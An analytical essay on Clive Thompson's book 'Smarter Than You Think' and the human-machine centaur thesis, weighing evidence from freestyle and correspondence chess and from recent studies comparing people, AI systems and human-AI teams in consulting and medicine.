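# Clive Thompson's Smarter Than You Think (2013) and the Human-Machine Centaur Thesis

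## What the book argues and how reviewers answered it

Clive Thompson is a technology journalist in Brooklyn who writes a column for *Wired* and contributes to *The New York Times Magazine*. In WNYC Studios' *Technology Making Us "Smarter Than You Think"*, he said that in the 1990s he had expected the internet to bring out the worst in people, but that his own reporting changed his mind.

Thompson's first book, *Smarter Than You Think: How Technology Is Changing Our Minds for the Better* (2013), argues that search engines, phones, blogs and cheap storage have, on balance, made people better thinkers. Many books had already been published on each side of this debate. The pessimist Thompson answers by name is Nicholas Carr, who wrote *The Shallows* (2010). In Thompson's summary, Carr holds that human thought improved as slow, linear print spread and began to decline when the internet arrived,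 because people who spend their days skimming and flipping between windows lose the ability to concentrate, which they need in order to understand. Carr described the change in himself: "I'm not thinking the way I used to think." He had earlier quoted Thompson on the benefits of digital memory and did not dispute them, but his subject was what people lost in exchange.

### One chess story, four claims

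Thompson opens with chess. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who responded by putting humans and computers on the same side. Chess players later called such a team a centaur. Thompson moves quickly from Kasparov's first public game of this kind, in 1998, to a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Two amateurs with ordinary desktop computers won it, and the entrants they beat included Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, playing by itself. Thompson concludes that humans and computers together are smarter at chess than either alone. He then extends the result to everyone who uses a search engine or a social network, writing that "we're all playing advanced chess these days."

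The story supports several claims that the book doesn't distinguish. Let P be how well a person does alone, M how well the machine does alone, and T how well the two do as a team.

The *augmentation claim* is that a person with a machine does better than the same person without it, or T > P. Thompson makes this claim when he writes that digital tools can make even amateurs "radically smarter" than they would be alone. The claim is modest, because even a weak player who copies every move from a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves) satisfies it.

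The *synergy claim* is that the team beats both the person alone and the machine alone (T > P and T > M). "Neither" is a synergy claim, and the victory over Hydra is the evidence for it. Augmentation is necessary for synergy but not sufficient. The synergy claim can also stop being true, because if M rises far enough, the person may have nothing left to add.

The *process claim* is that skill at working with the machine matters more than skill in the subject. Thompson ranks a grandmaster alone below a grandmaster with a laptop, and both below amateurs who are extremely good at using the machine's help. The claim is about how human-machine teams compare with each other, so it could hold even in a field where the best machine alone beats every team.

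The *mind claim* is that using digital tools improves people's own thinking, as well as what they produce with the tools. In the notation, P itself goes up. Thompson makes this claim in the subtitle of *Smarter Than You Think* and states it outright at the end of the first chapter, where he writes that the tools can leave people smarter "even when we're not actively using them." His evidence is again from chess. In the Soviet Union of the 1970s, a gifted child needed a grandmaster for a teacher and, in a handful of cases, access to an elite Moscow library of games transcribed on paper. From the 1980s, anyone could buy hundreds of thousands of games on CD-ROM and quickly test ideas against software. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. After that, players broke the record twenty times by Thompson's count, and Sergey Karjakin earned the title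 at twelve in 2002. This is the right kind of evidence because players earn the title without a computer at the board, but it does not rule out other changes in those years that might also have produced younger grandmasters.

Carr's argument addresses only the last of the four. Someone could accept everything in *The Shallows* and still believe that people with computers get more done, or even that they outplay computers playing alone.

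### What the tools do for thinking

Beyond chess, Thompson organizes his case around three "biases" of digital tools. He takes the word from Harold Innis, a communication scholar who used it for the behavior a new tool encourages. Digital tools push people to habitually record what they once rarely recorded, make it easier to find connections between ideas, pictures and people, and encourage an enormous amount of communication and publishing.

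Thompson bases this on the philosopher Andy Clark's "extended mind" theory, which holds that humans have always moved parts of their thinking onto tools. The physicist Richard Feynman once objected when a historian called his notebooks a record of his work. He insisted that they were the work, because he did his thinking on the paper. Anyone who agrees with Feynman will find it hard to separate P from T, which may be why Thompson moves so easily from claiming better results to claiming better minds.

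The chapter on memory in *Smarter Than You Think* begins with how poor unaided memory is. In 1962 the psychologist Daniel Offer questioned a group of fourteen-year-old boys, and 82 percent said that their parents used corporal punishment. When he asked the same people thirty-four years later, only a third remembered their parents hitting them. Thompson contrasts this with people who record nearly everything. Deb Roy, a speech scientist at MIT, was expecting a son in 2005 and wired his house with cameras and microphones to study how the boy would learn to talk. The system ran for two years and produced about 300 gigabytes a day. Roy's students found that the boy's rate of new words dropped just as he began to use many more two-word sentences. The recordings also showed that Roy had misremembered his son's first steps. He recalled a sunny morning with his wife in the kitchen, but the video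 showed that it was evening and that the woman there was his own mother.

A person with an archive like Roy's plainly knows more than the same person without it, so the case supports the augmentation claim, but Roy's own memory did not improve. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Book Review* highlights another of Thompson's subjects, Thad Starner of Georgia Tech, who wears a computer with a tiny screen built into his glasses. Starner looks things up so often that he remembers them, and his memory has, if anything, improved. This is evidence for the mind claim, though it comes from one unusual man.

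Thompson defends search engines using the psychologist Daniel Wegner's idea of *transactive memory*, which means remembering who or what holds a piece of information instead of the information itself. In the 1980s Wegner, who taught at Harvard, noticed that couples divide up the work of remembering. One spouse might keep track of birthdays while the other knows the bank account numbers. *Is Google wrecking our memory?* (2013), an excerpt from the book, argues that people have begun to treat search engines as they have long treated their spouses and colleagues.

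Thompson first argues that sharing memory helps. In one experiment, people learned to assemble a radio and took a test a week later. Those who trained and took the test in the same group remembered more steps and made fewer mistakes than people who worked alone. He then argues that people also share memory with machines. Betsy Sparrow, a former student of Wegner's, had subjects type trivia into a computer and told them whether it would save each item. They were less likely to remember the facts the computer had saved, but better at remembering that it had saved them.

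Thompson does not deny that something is lost here, but he argues that people mostly hand over what bores them. Maria Popova, in The Marginalian's *"Tip-of-the-Tongue Syndrome"* (2013), quotes his supporting example, a 1979 experiment in which baseball fans recalled far more of an invented half inning than people who barely knew the game. Wegner was more cautious about his own idea, warning in *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories* that the internet may weaken the impulse to commit even important new facts to memory. If so, a search engine is a different kind of partner from a spouse, and Thompson's comparison of the two is less reassuring.

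In the third chapter, *Public Thinking*, Thompson turns to publishing and estimates that people write at least 3.6 trillion words a day in email and on social media. He admits that most of it is bad, but he is struck by how little most adults wrote before. He asked his mother, a well-read woman of seventy-seven, when she had last written a paragraph, and she could think of nothing significant in the past ten years.

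Thompson argues that writing for readers should improve thinking, because an audience exposes weak points in an argument that seemed fine in the writer's head. His favorite evidence is a 2008 study by Vanderbilt University researchers, in which several dozen four- and five-year-olds had to predict the next item in patterns of colored bugs. One group worked in silence, another explained its reasoning to a tape recorder, and the third explained it to their mothers, who listened without helping. The children who explained their reasoning to their mothers did best on harder patterns, solving about twice as many as the silent group.

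That experiment didn't involve a computer, so Thompson's argument also depends on a comment thread doing for an adult what an attentive mother does for a five-year-old. He cites studies in which students write longer, better organized or better sourced work when they have real readers, along with the testimony of bloggers. Both are good evidence about what people produce for an audience, but not about what they can do afterward without one.

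Publishing also connects strangers, which brings in the second bias. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, including oxygen and logarithms. Thompson concludes that good ideas are common and that isolation wastes them. His example of people connecting is Ushahidi, a website for mapping violence. After Kenya's rigged 2007 election, the blogger Ory Okolloh asked in a post whether any programmers could map the attacks. A friend read it and called a programmer he knew, and within days they had a working site.

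The most striking case of collaboration comes from players of Foldit, an online game in which people fold a virtual protein into shape. Researchers had X-ray data on an enzyme from a monkey virus in the same family as HIV, but the usual way of turning such data into a structure starts from a model that is already roughly right, and nobody had one. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* reports that "countless attempts" had failed before software found the solution, starting from a model that Foldit players had built.

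According to the publisher's summary in ChessBase's *Smarter Than You Think* (2013), the gamers took one month to solve a puzzle that had baffled HIV scientists for a decade. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Crowdsourcing Really Spark Innovation?* gives the time as three weeks. Both accounts omit the researchers' software, which completed the solution. When the software is included, this is probably the best support for the synergy claim outside chess, because earlier attempts without the players had failed and the players' model was not yet a solved structure.

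### What Thompson concedes, and his reply to Carr

The book is less optimistic than its subtitle. Thompson writes that amateurs can become "radically smarter" if they understand how their tools work, but he calls this "a big assumption." He worries because transactive memory works when people know their partners' strengths and blind spots. Search companies keep their algorithms secret, so users cannot learn a search engine's biases the way they learn a spouse's. Thompson contrasts this with a public library, which does not intentionally hide how it works.

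Thompson also tells students that they still have to memorize a great deal, because creative insight comes from mulling over what they already know. He warns against overreliance on technology too, citing the chess player Christoph Natsidis, whom a referee caught consulting chess software on his phone during a tournament game in 2011. In the chapter on public thinking, Thompson writes that online abuse falls hardest on women and minorities, and that "there's a lot of bad to accept" along with the good. He admits that he chose material that accentuates the positive, in part because readers have had so many apocalyptic warnings.

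Thompson agrees with the critics about distraction, and told WNYC Studios that it was the one criticism he endorsed "wholeheartedly." He described a phone as a gateway to six or seven multinational companies competing to sell advertisements. He had hoped to find software that would fix the problem but found none. His remedy is to monitor one's own attention and to take a weekly day of rest from the devices, which he says he mostly keeps.

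Thompson's reply to Carr is mainly about the brain. He argues that neuroscientists understand too little about complex thought for anyone to claim that the internet is rewiring it, for better or worse. He says Carr cited only one brain-scanning study that looked specifically at people using the web, and that its results were ambiguous. Scans can also mislead. When researchers scanned new parents listening to their babies' cries, they saw activity similar to that of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the parents were only being watchful. Thompson also argues from history. Leibniz feared that the "horrible mass of books" would bring back barbarism, but scholars learned to cope by compiling extracts and building better reference tools.

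This is a fair answer to anyone who rests the case on brain scans. It does little to rebut the rest of Carr's argument, because a claim about lost concentration can be true or false whatever the scans show, and Thompson has already partly conceded that claim. The two men disagree about whether the gains outweigh the loss. The argument from history supports Thompson only if digital tools affect concentration the way books do, and digital tools can interrupt their users with alerts, which books don't do.

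### The reviews

The most prominent review, Walter Isaacson's *Book Review* for *The New York Times*, was also among the warmest. Isaacson called the book "judicious and insightful" and took the chess story as its central lesson. He told that story more strongly than Thompson had, writing that human-machine teams "consistently" beat both grandmasters and superfast machines, even without the best players or the most powerful computers. Thompson's chapter describes only one drawn match and one tournament. First Things' *Making Us Smarter* repeated the stronger version, opening with the claim that the most powerful intelligence comes from people and computers working together. The piece is mostly a digest of Isaacson's review and takes all its quotations from him. The magazine gives its own verdict in one sentence at the end, saying that reality is no doubt more a matter of pros and cons, but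 that it is refreshing to have a contrarian check one's skepticism.

Others praised the book for its moderation. *Digital Evolution*, a review in Reason that the Mercatus Center republished, contrasted pessimists from Neil Postman to Carr with optimists such as Clay Shirky and Kevin Kelly. It placed Thompson with the optimists but credited him with a "reasoned middle-ground position" because he hears the pessimists out. The reviewer also thought Thompson had shown that successful adaptation is "almost certain," which is more than Thompson claims. The review quotes his remark that nobody has yet studied the long-term effects of relying on intimate digital memory.

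The sharpest criticism concerned power and money. Silverman, who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Times under the headline *Clive Thompson's 'Smarter Than You Think' a digital love letter*, accepted that technology makes people smarter "by some measures" but objected to the conclusions Thompson draws from his stories. Ushahidi worked, but Silverman asked what would happen if people filed false reports or someone used such a map to hunt down those who complained. A Chinese town organized a successful protest on social media, but the government also watches its citizens through digital media and pays bloggers to spread its propaganda. A Twitter campaign helped free the journalist Mona Eltahawy from Egyptian custody, though many other protesters were less fortunate.

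Thompson had anticipated some of this. Silverman acknowledges that the book describes how authoritarian governments use digital surveillance, and he quotes its warning that the tools can leave people "prey to the manipulation of the toolmakers." But he objects that the book gives such dangers too little space, and a few pages of warning do not really answer that objection.

Silverman's best example is Ethan Hein, a Brooklyn musician who wrote about ninety thousand words in a year on the question-and-answer site Quora. Thompson presents Hein as a model of public thinking, but Silverman sees unpaid labor for a richly funded start-up, and he argues that many of the services Thompson admires make their money from their users' work and data. The chapter partly answers this objection. Hein says that he enjoys contributing and would otherwise spend the time on a video game, and users of a similar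 Korean site gave altruistic reasons. These reasons explain why people write for free, but they don't address Silverman's point about who profits.

The writer Scott Berkun raised a different objection in his 2014 *Book Review*. He enjoyed the stories but doubted that they supported the premise, because so many are about exceptional people. Gordon Bell, who photographs his life at one-minute intervals, holds the National Medal of Technology, and Starner directs a research group. Berkun wrote that "Thompson doesn't say" whether technology can make people smarter if they aren't already smart.

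This objection is slightly overstated, since Thompson includes the chess amateurs, the preschoolers with their bugs, and the college students writing for Wikipedia to answer it. But it has force against the chapter on memory, where Roy and Bell are the main examples. Thompson also partly concedes it when he writes that digital tools are not "magical pixie dust" and reward only people who work hard to master them. If the benefits go to diligent people, a reporter looking for benefits will find diligent people.

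Berkun also accused the book of treating technology as either good or bad, when the same invention can help one person and put another out of work. This criticism fits the subtitle better than the text, which compares digital life to living in a crowded city, with its mix of stress and creativity. His complaint about definitions is harder to answer, because Thompson never settles what "smart" means. Berkun suspected that this omission favors abilities computers are good at, such as storing and recalling data, over choosing a career or being a good friend. Silverman had made a similar remark about efficiency and the quick recall of trivia. Thompson does say he will look at how people behave, the quality of what they make, and what social scientists can measure. Those are sensible things to examine, but they do not establish which results would count as a mind changed for the better.

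## The chess evidence, from 1998 to today

In June 1998, Garry Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov, a leading Bulgarian grandmaster, in León, Spain. Each player could consult a computer during the games, a format Kasparov called *advanced chess*. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3.

Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, attributed the change to tactics. He had been the better calculator, but now the engines calculated for both men. He also conceded that the games were far from perfect, because the clock left little time to consult the machines. The León match had only six games, and neither man faced an engine playing alone, so it could not test the synergy claim. At most it suggests that giving two people the same kind of help narrows the gap between them.

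The essay matters more for Kasparov's conclusion about the 2005 tournament. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and, "more remarkably," to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The first comparison is a synergy claim and the second is the process claim. Thompson quotes the essay, and his own ranking of grandmasters and amateurs closely follows Kasparov's conclusion.

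### How two amateurs won in 2005

The open format of the 2005 tournament is called *freestyle chess*. ChessBase hosted the event on its online server, and first prize was $10,000. The sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, was also developing Hydra. Forty-eight entrants played a qualifier. Titled players and the prominent computer teams joined for the main event, which had 43 entrants and eight rounds. The top eight then played knockout matches of four games each. Each side had an hour per game plus fifteen seconds per move.

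An entry called ZackS won both the qualifier and the main event by a full point. Its members stayed anonymous, and spectators guessed that Kasparov was helping them. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that he denied it. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with another strong player and computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two friends from New Hampshire who told their story in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Cramton had an Elo rating of 1685 and Stephen 1381. Elo ratings estimate a player's strength from past results, and grandmasters usually have about 2500. By the standard formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. The pair used three ordinary computers, one of which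 belonged to Cramton's father.

They began each move with a short list of candidates, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each man then explored different lines on his own. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They said their strengths included detailed knowledge of how each engine evaluated certain types of position, and an ability to see past the "horizon effect", in which an engine misjudges a position because the decisive event lies just beyond its search depth.

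The third game of the final shows how much of the work they did beforehand. After two draws, they dropped their usual line against Dobrov's opening, because he had clearly prepared for it, and switched to one that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games against engines. On move 16 they pushed a pawn where White usually retreated a bishop, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game months earlier. They were still playing prepared moves and had more time on the clock than at the start. Stephen thought that two moves later Dobrov's position might already have been lost for practical purposes.

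Later in the same game they rejected the move that nearly all their engines ranked first, because they preferred a plan that would push Dobrov's queen out of place. This fits Thompson's account of amateurs who knew when to overrule the machine. His phrase "relative newbies" fits them less well. Cramton had played for about nine years and coached a school team. Stephen said in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) that his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. The pair had weak tournament ratings but deep knowledge of particular openings, which ratings measure poorly. Their victory is good evidence that ratings miss some of what a centaur needs, but weaker evidence that chess knowledge hardly matters.

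### Did they beat Hydra?

Thompson writes that Cramton and Stephen "beat Hydra", and he bases his synergy claim on that victory. Hydra's developers entered two versions in the tournament's main event, and neither reached the knockout stage. Hydra was nonetheless strong, and days after the tournament it decisively beat the world's seventh-ranked grandmaster in a match.

| Entry | Who or what played | Main event score (out of 8) | Outcome |
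|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with three computers | 6.5 | Won the tournament |
| Dieb Fritz | Engine alone | 5 | Lost in the quarter-finals |
| Ares01 | 32-processor Hydra with some human help | 4 | Eliminated |
| Zor_champ | 16-processor Hydra alone | 3.5 | Eliminated |

The developers had installed the larger Hydra only two days before the event and had not fully tested it. They reported no such problem with the smaller one.

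No report from the time describes a game between ZackS and either machine. They could not have met in the knockout stage, where ZackS played Rentner2, Tank1 and Dobrov, or in the qualifier, which the prominent computer teams skipped. They could have met only in the eight-round main event, where each entrant played at most eight of the 42 others. ChessBase's report on those rounds gives the standings but not the pairings, and the winners' long account of their own games never mentions Hydra. Kasparov's essay does not credit ZackS with such a win either. He wrote that Hydra was no match for "a strong human player using a relatively weak laptop", a description that fits two amateurs poorly.

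So they may have played Hydra, but these accounts don't support the claim that they beat it. They did finish three points ahead of the Hydra that played alone. This is arguably better evidence for the synergy claim than a single win, since it rests on eight games by each side.

Like Hydra's result, the results from the rest of the field support the synergy claim. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Dieb Fritz, the only engine to reach the quarter-finals on its own, then lost to a grandmaster using a weaker machine. It is hard to say how surprising these results are without knowing how many engines entered alone.

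Before the final, ChessBase concluded that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster armed with a computer. ZackS was the only exception in the last eight. Kasparov relied on that exception when he claimed that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The other teams in the last eight do not support that claim.

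### Chess skill and centaur skill

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) provide a better test of the process claim because they study many teams. They collected the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017 and identified 112 players who also had records in ordinary chess, which let them compare the same people with and without an engine. In the engine tournaments, the programs played by themselves, but people chose the programs and adjusted their settings.

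In ordinary games, a rating one standard deviation higher (183 points) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, a higher rating made almost no difference, apart from slightly reducing the risk of a loss. The engine's rating did not predict results either, probably because anyone could get a top engine for little or nothing.

Skill as a centaur did predict results. The researchers estimated it from each player's earlier centaur games and found that an increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. Centaur skill was unrelated to ordinary chess skill. A lack of strong chess players is unlikely to explain these findings, because the average rating in the first centaur tournaments of 2005 was 2,462, close to the 2,487 in ordinary play. Strong players gradually left in later years, but the findings held when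 the researchers looked only at 2005 to 2008.

This is the best evidence for the process claim in chess, and it is much stronger than the story of ZackS. But the researchers measured centaur skill by its results, so it is unclear what the skill consists of. It might include judgment about when to trust an engine, but also a better file of prepared openings or a faster computer. The new skill also mattered only about a third as much as the old one had. Draws rose from 39 percent of ordinary games to 54 percent of centaur games and 77 percent of engine games, so players had less to gain from being better at anything.

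The study cannot test the synergy claim, because both sides in a centaur game have a machine. The result shows which team has the higher T, but not whether either team's T is higher than M, the strength of the engine alone. If every human intervention made the engine's play slightly worse, the player who interfered least would win most often and would look like a skilled centaur in the data, even though the engine would have done better alone.

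Kasparov has described good partnership in similar terms. In Wired's *Garry Kasparov has made peace with AI* (2020), he said he would rather have an experienced nurse than a top professor work with a powerful medical AI system. The nurse would understand that she "must add only a little bit", while the professor would want to challenge the machine. If the useful human contribution keeps shrinking, it will eventually reach zero.

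### Centaurs against engines

Testing the synergy claim requires games between centaurs and engines, or at least a common measure of how well each plays. Doubts about the human contribution predate Thompson's book. When Kasparov's essay appeared, Chow (2010) replied in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, a post to a mathematics mailing list, that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking". He pointed out that the 2005 tournament came two years before Rybka, a much stronger engine, came to dominate computer chess.

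The economist Tyler Cowen made freestyle chess a central example in *Average Is Over*, published the same year as Thompson's book. He argued that a human with a computer beats a computer alone, provided the human knows what he is doing. By November 2013 he was less sure. In *What are humans still good for?* (2013), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the best human-computer teams were stronger than engines in about 2008, in games with ninety minutes per side, but that "2013 or 2014 may be another story." Some commentators thought people still helped when they had a day for each move. In games lasting a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time.

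Cowen drew on data from the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan. In a new version of his study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan (2013) used the engine Stockfish 4 to judge moves from the eight big freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and from engines playing alone in the same years. He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone. A performance is one entrant's games in one event or part of a match. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100 when he ranked performances by how often the players chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half of the top places when he ranked them by average error per move.

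The second ranking is probably the better guide to strength, because a player who picks a different but equally good move scores worse on matching without playing any worse. Regan's data therefore show that freestyle teams of that period were at least competitive with the engines, but not that they were clearly ahead.

A year later, *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported on a direct test, a tournament that Nickel was directing. Before each round, the thirty participants chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines playing alone, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. By the Elo formula, this is an advantage of about 40 points, roughly a twentieth of the gap that Cramton and Stephen overcame in 2005.

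Even that may overstate the human contribution. If centaurs and engines were equally strong, a split at least this uneven in 37 decisive games would occur by chance about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one. Against one private engine on very fast hardware, they had no advantage, with four wins for each side and 22 draws.

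By 2017 centaurs had lost their lead over engines. An engine called Zor reportedly won that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a player called Ozymandias compiled a table that corrected for mouse slips and lost connections, and it gave Zor 11.5 points from 20 games and the best centaurs 11. He noted that Zor had faced some unusually weak opponents. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion among the players, the highest-placed centaur complained that only a tie-break had put him third.

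A margin of half a point does not show that engines had become better than centaurs. Ozymandias still thought a centaur played slightly better, but he called the difference "negligible" and wrote that playing as a centaur had become more a matter of style than strength. Another participant in the discussion observed that most wins came from errors in prepared openings or from games against weak entrants.

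Kasparov remained confident. When Cowen asked him that spring whether a human with a set of programs was still better than the strongest program alone, he answered, "There's no doubt about it." In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), he added that it depends on the operator, who need not be a very strong player, and said that he was not a good operator himself. He offered no recent games as evidence. The example they discussed also favored the human side. Cowen imagined a person consulting several programs, including Stockfish, against a cluster of computers running Rybka, an engine whose dominance had ended in about 2010, by Nickel's account. A person with a newer engine might well beat an older one without contributing anything to the win.

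### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess should be where people have the best chance of helping an engine, because they have days to think about a move and the rules allow engines. Until recently, people could still help. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, describes an earlier win, from 2017, against the reigning Russian champion. On the twelfth move he played a new idea that seemed to lose a piece, both at first glance and to an engine searching only a few moves ahead. Edwards had found the move before the game and confirmed with a computer that it worked. This is the kind of partnership Thompson describes, in which a person supplies an idea and a machine checks it.

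Edwards says neural-network engines then changed everything within about two years. He won the world title with only two wins and "considerable fortune", since one came from a clerical error. In 1996 he had won a North American event with nine more wins than losses. One of his games in the world final shows how hard it had become to win. He planned to force an opponent's pawn forward, square by square, until White's pieces could break through. The first step took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for his opponent to claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

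The next championship final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because a former world champion, A. S. Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The following final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organizers could not find 17 qualified people willing to play. By the time of Tani's 2026 report, 54 percent of its games had finished, all drawn.

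No engine plays alone in these finals, so they have the same limitation as other games between centaurs. They do, however, show a ceiling on what a person can add. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person cannot improve on an engine that never makes a losing mistake. T then equals M, so the synergy claim fails even if the person does no harm. The process claim also loses its practical meaning, because the most skillful partner and a merely competent one both draw. Work outside chess often has no such ceiling, so a person might keep adding something for longer, even when the machine is better at most of the job.

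## Whether people working with AI outperform AI alone

Chess engines became so reliable that a human partner had almost nothing left to correct. The same can happen in any job where a person checks a machine's answers.

### When a human checker helps

Suppose an AI answers a set of questions, each answer is simply right or wrong, and a person reviews them all and may change any of them. The AI gets a share *a* right. The person corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors but also spoils a share *w* of its right answers. The team's accuracy is then

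T = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The AI alone scores *a*, so the team does better only if (1 − a)c is larger than aw. In other words, the person must rescue more answers than they ruin. Rearranging gives

c/w > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the AI's ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which climbs steeply as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | c/w must exceed | Share of right answers a person can spoil before the benefit is gone, if they correct half the errors |
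|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

An AI that is 99 percent accurate gets only ten answers in a thousand wrong. If a person reviewing its work fixes five of those but makes five correct answers wrong, the overall accuracy stays the same.

The formula does not include the person's own accuracy. Someone less accurate than the AI can still improve its work if they know which answers to leave alone. Kasparov's experienced nurse, who adds only a little, has a very low *w*.

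This simplified illustration counts all errors as equally serious, although catching one fatal mistake may justify several needless changes. It also assumes that the AI does the whole job and the person revises it afterward. People often set the goal or do the parts of the work they are better at, and *c* and *w* don't measure either contribution.

### The evidence up to 2023, and an update

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two as a team. On average, teams showed augmentation, outperforming people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. They did not show synergy, because they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever partner was better alone.

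The average combines two opposite results. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better. In one of the pooled studies, the AI was 73 percent accurate on two different tasks, which puts the threshold for c/w at 2.7 on both. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent.

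Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, the process claim is somewhat doubtful outside chess, because skill in using the machine would depend on skill in the subject.

The type of task mattered too. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options. They did significantly better on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, than on these choices. Their gain of 0.19 over the better partner on creative tasks could still be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

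Most of those experiments did not involve *generative AI*, systems such as chatbots and coding agents that produce text, code or images on request. In the best-known early experiment that did, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent higher than the work of consultants without it. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

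Dell'Acqua and colleagues noticed two successful styles of work among consultants using AI. They called those who divided the job between themselves and the AI "centaurs", and those who constantly passed work back and forth with it "cyborgs". This sense of "centaur" is narrower than the one in chess. The main comparison was between consultants with and without GPT-4, so the results do not establish whether either style beats the AI alone.

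The update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples. The results were similar to the earlier ones. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Removing the outliers reduces the loss to 0.20.

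Teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The checking formula leaves out this contribution. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Many of the best recent comparisons come from medicine, because researchers can give the same cases to doctors, to an AI, and to doctors using one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

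A natural explanation is that the physicians did not know how to use a chatbot. Everett and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built the collaboration into the software. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave it second, compared with 75 percent using ordinary resources. Neither arrangement beat the AI alone, which scored 90 percent, but the gap was not statistically significant, so better design may have closed much of it.

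*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a dermatology experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one physician's accuracy fell.

Over the 736 decisions, however, the AI's answer was right 644 times, or 87.5 percent. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so *c* was about 34 percent. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so *w* was about 10 percent. The ratio of *c* to *w* was 3.2, but with an AI that accurate, it had to be more than 7 for the physicians to outperform the AI alone. If they had always copied the AI, they would have got 36 more answers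 right.

Most of the loss came from stubbornness, since in 61 of the 67 spoiled cases the physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's correct one. But physicians also trusted the AI too much when its sources looked convincing. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that citations, which should make checking easier, can make some errors harder to catch.

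The physicians used a system built on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model by 2026 standards. On a larger set of similar questions, the same system running on GPT-5 scored 93 percent, which would raise the threshold for c/w above 13.

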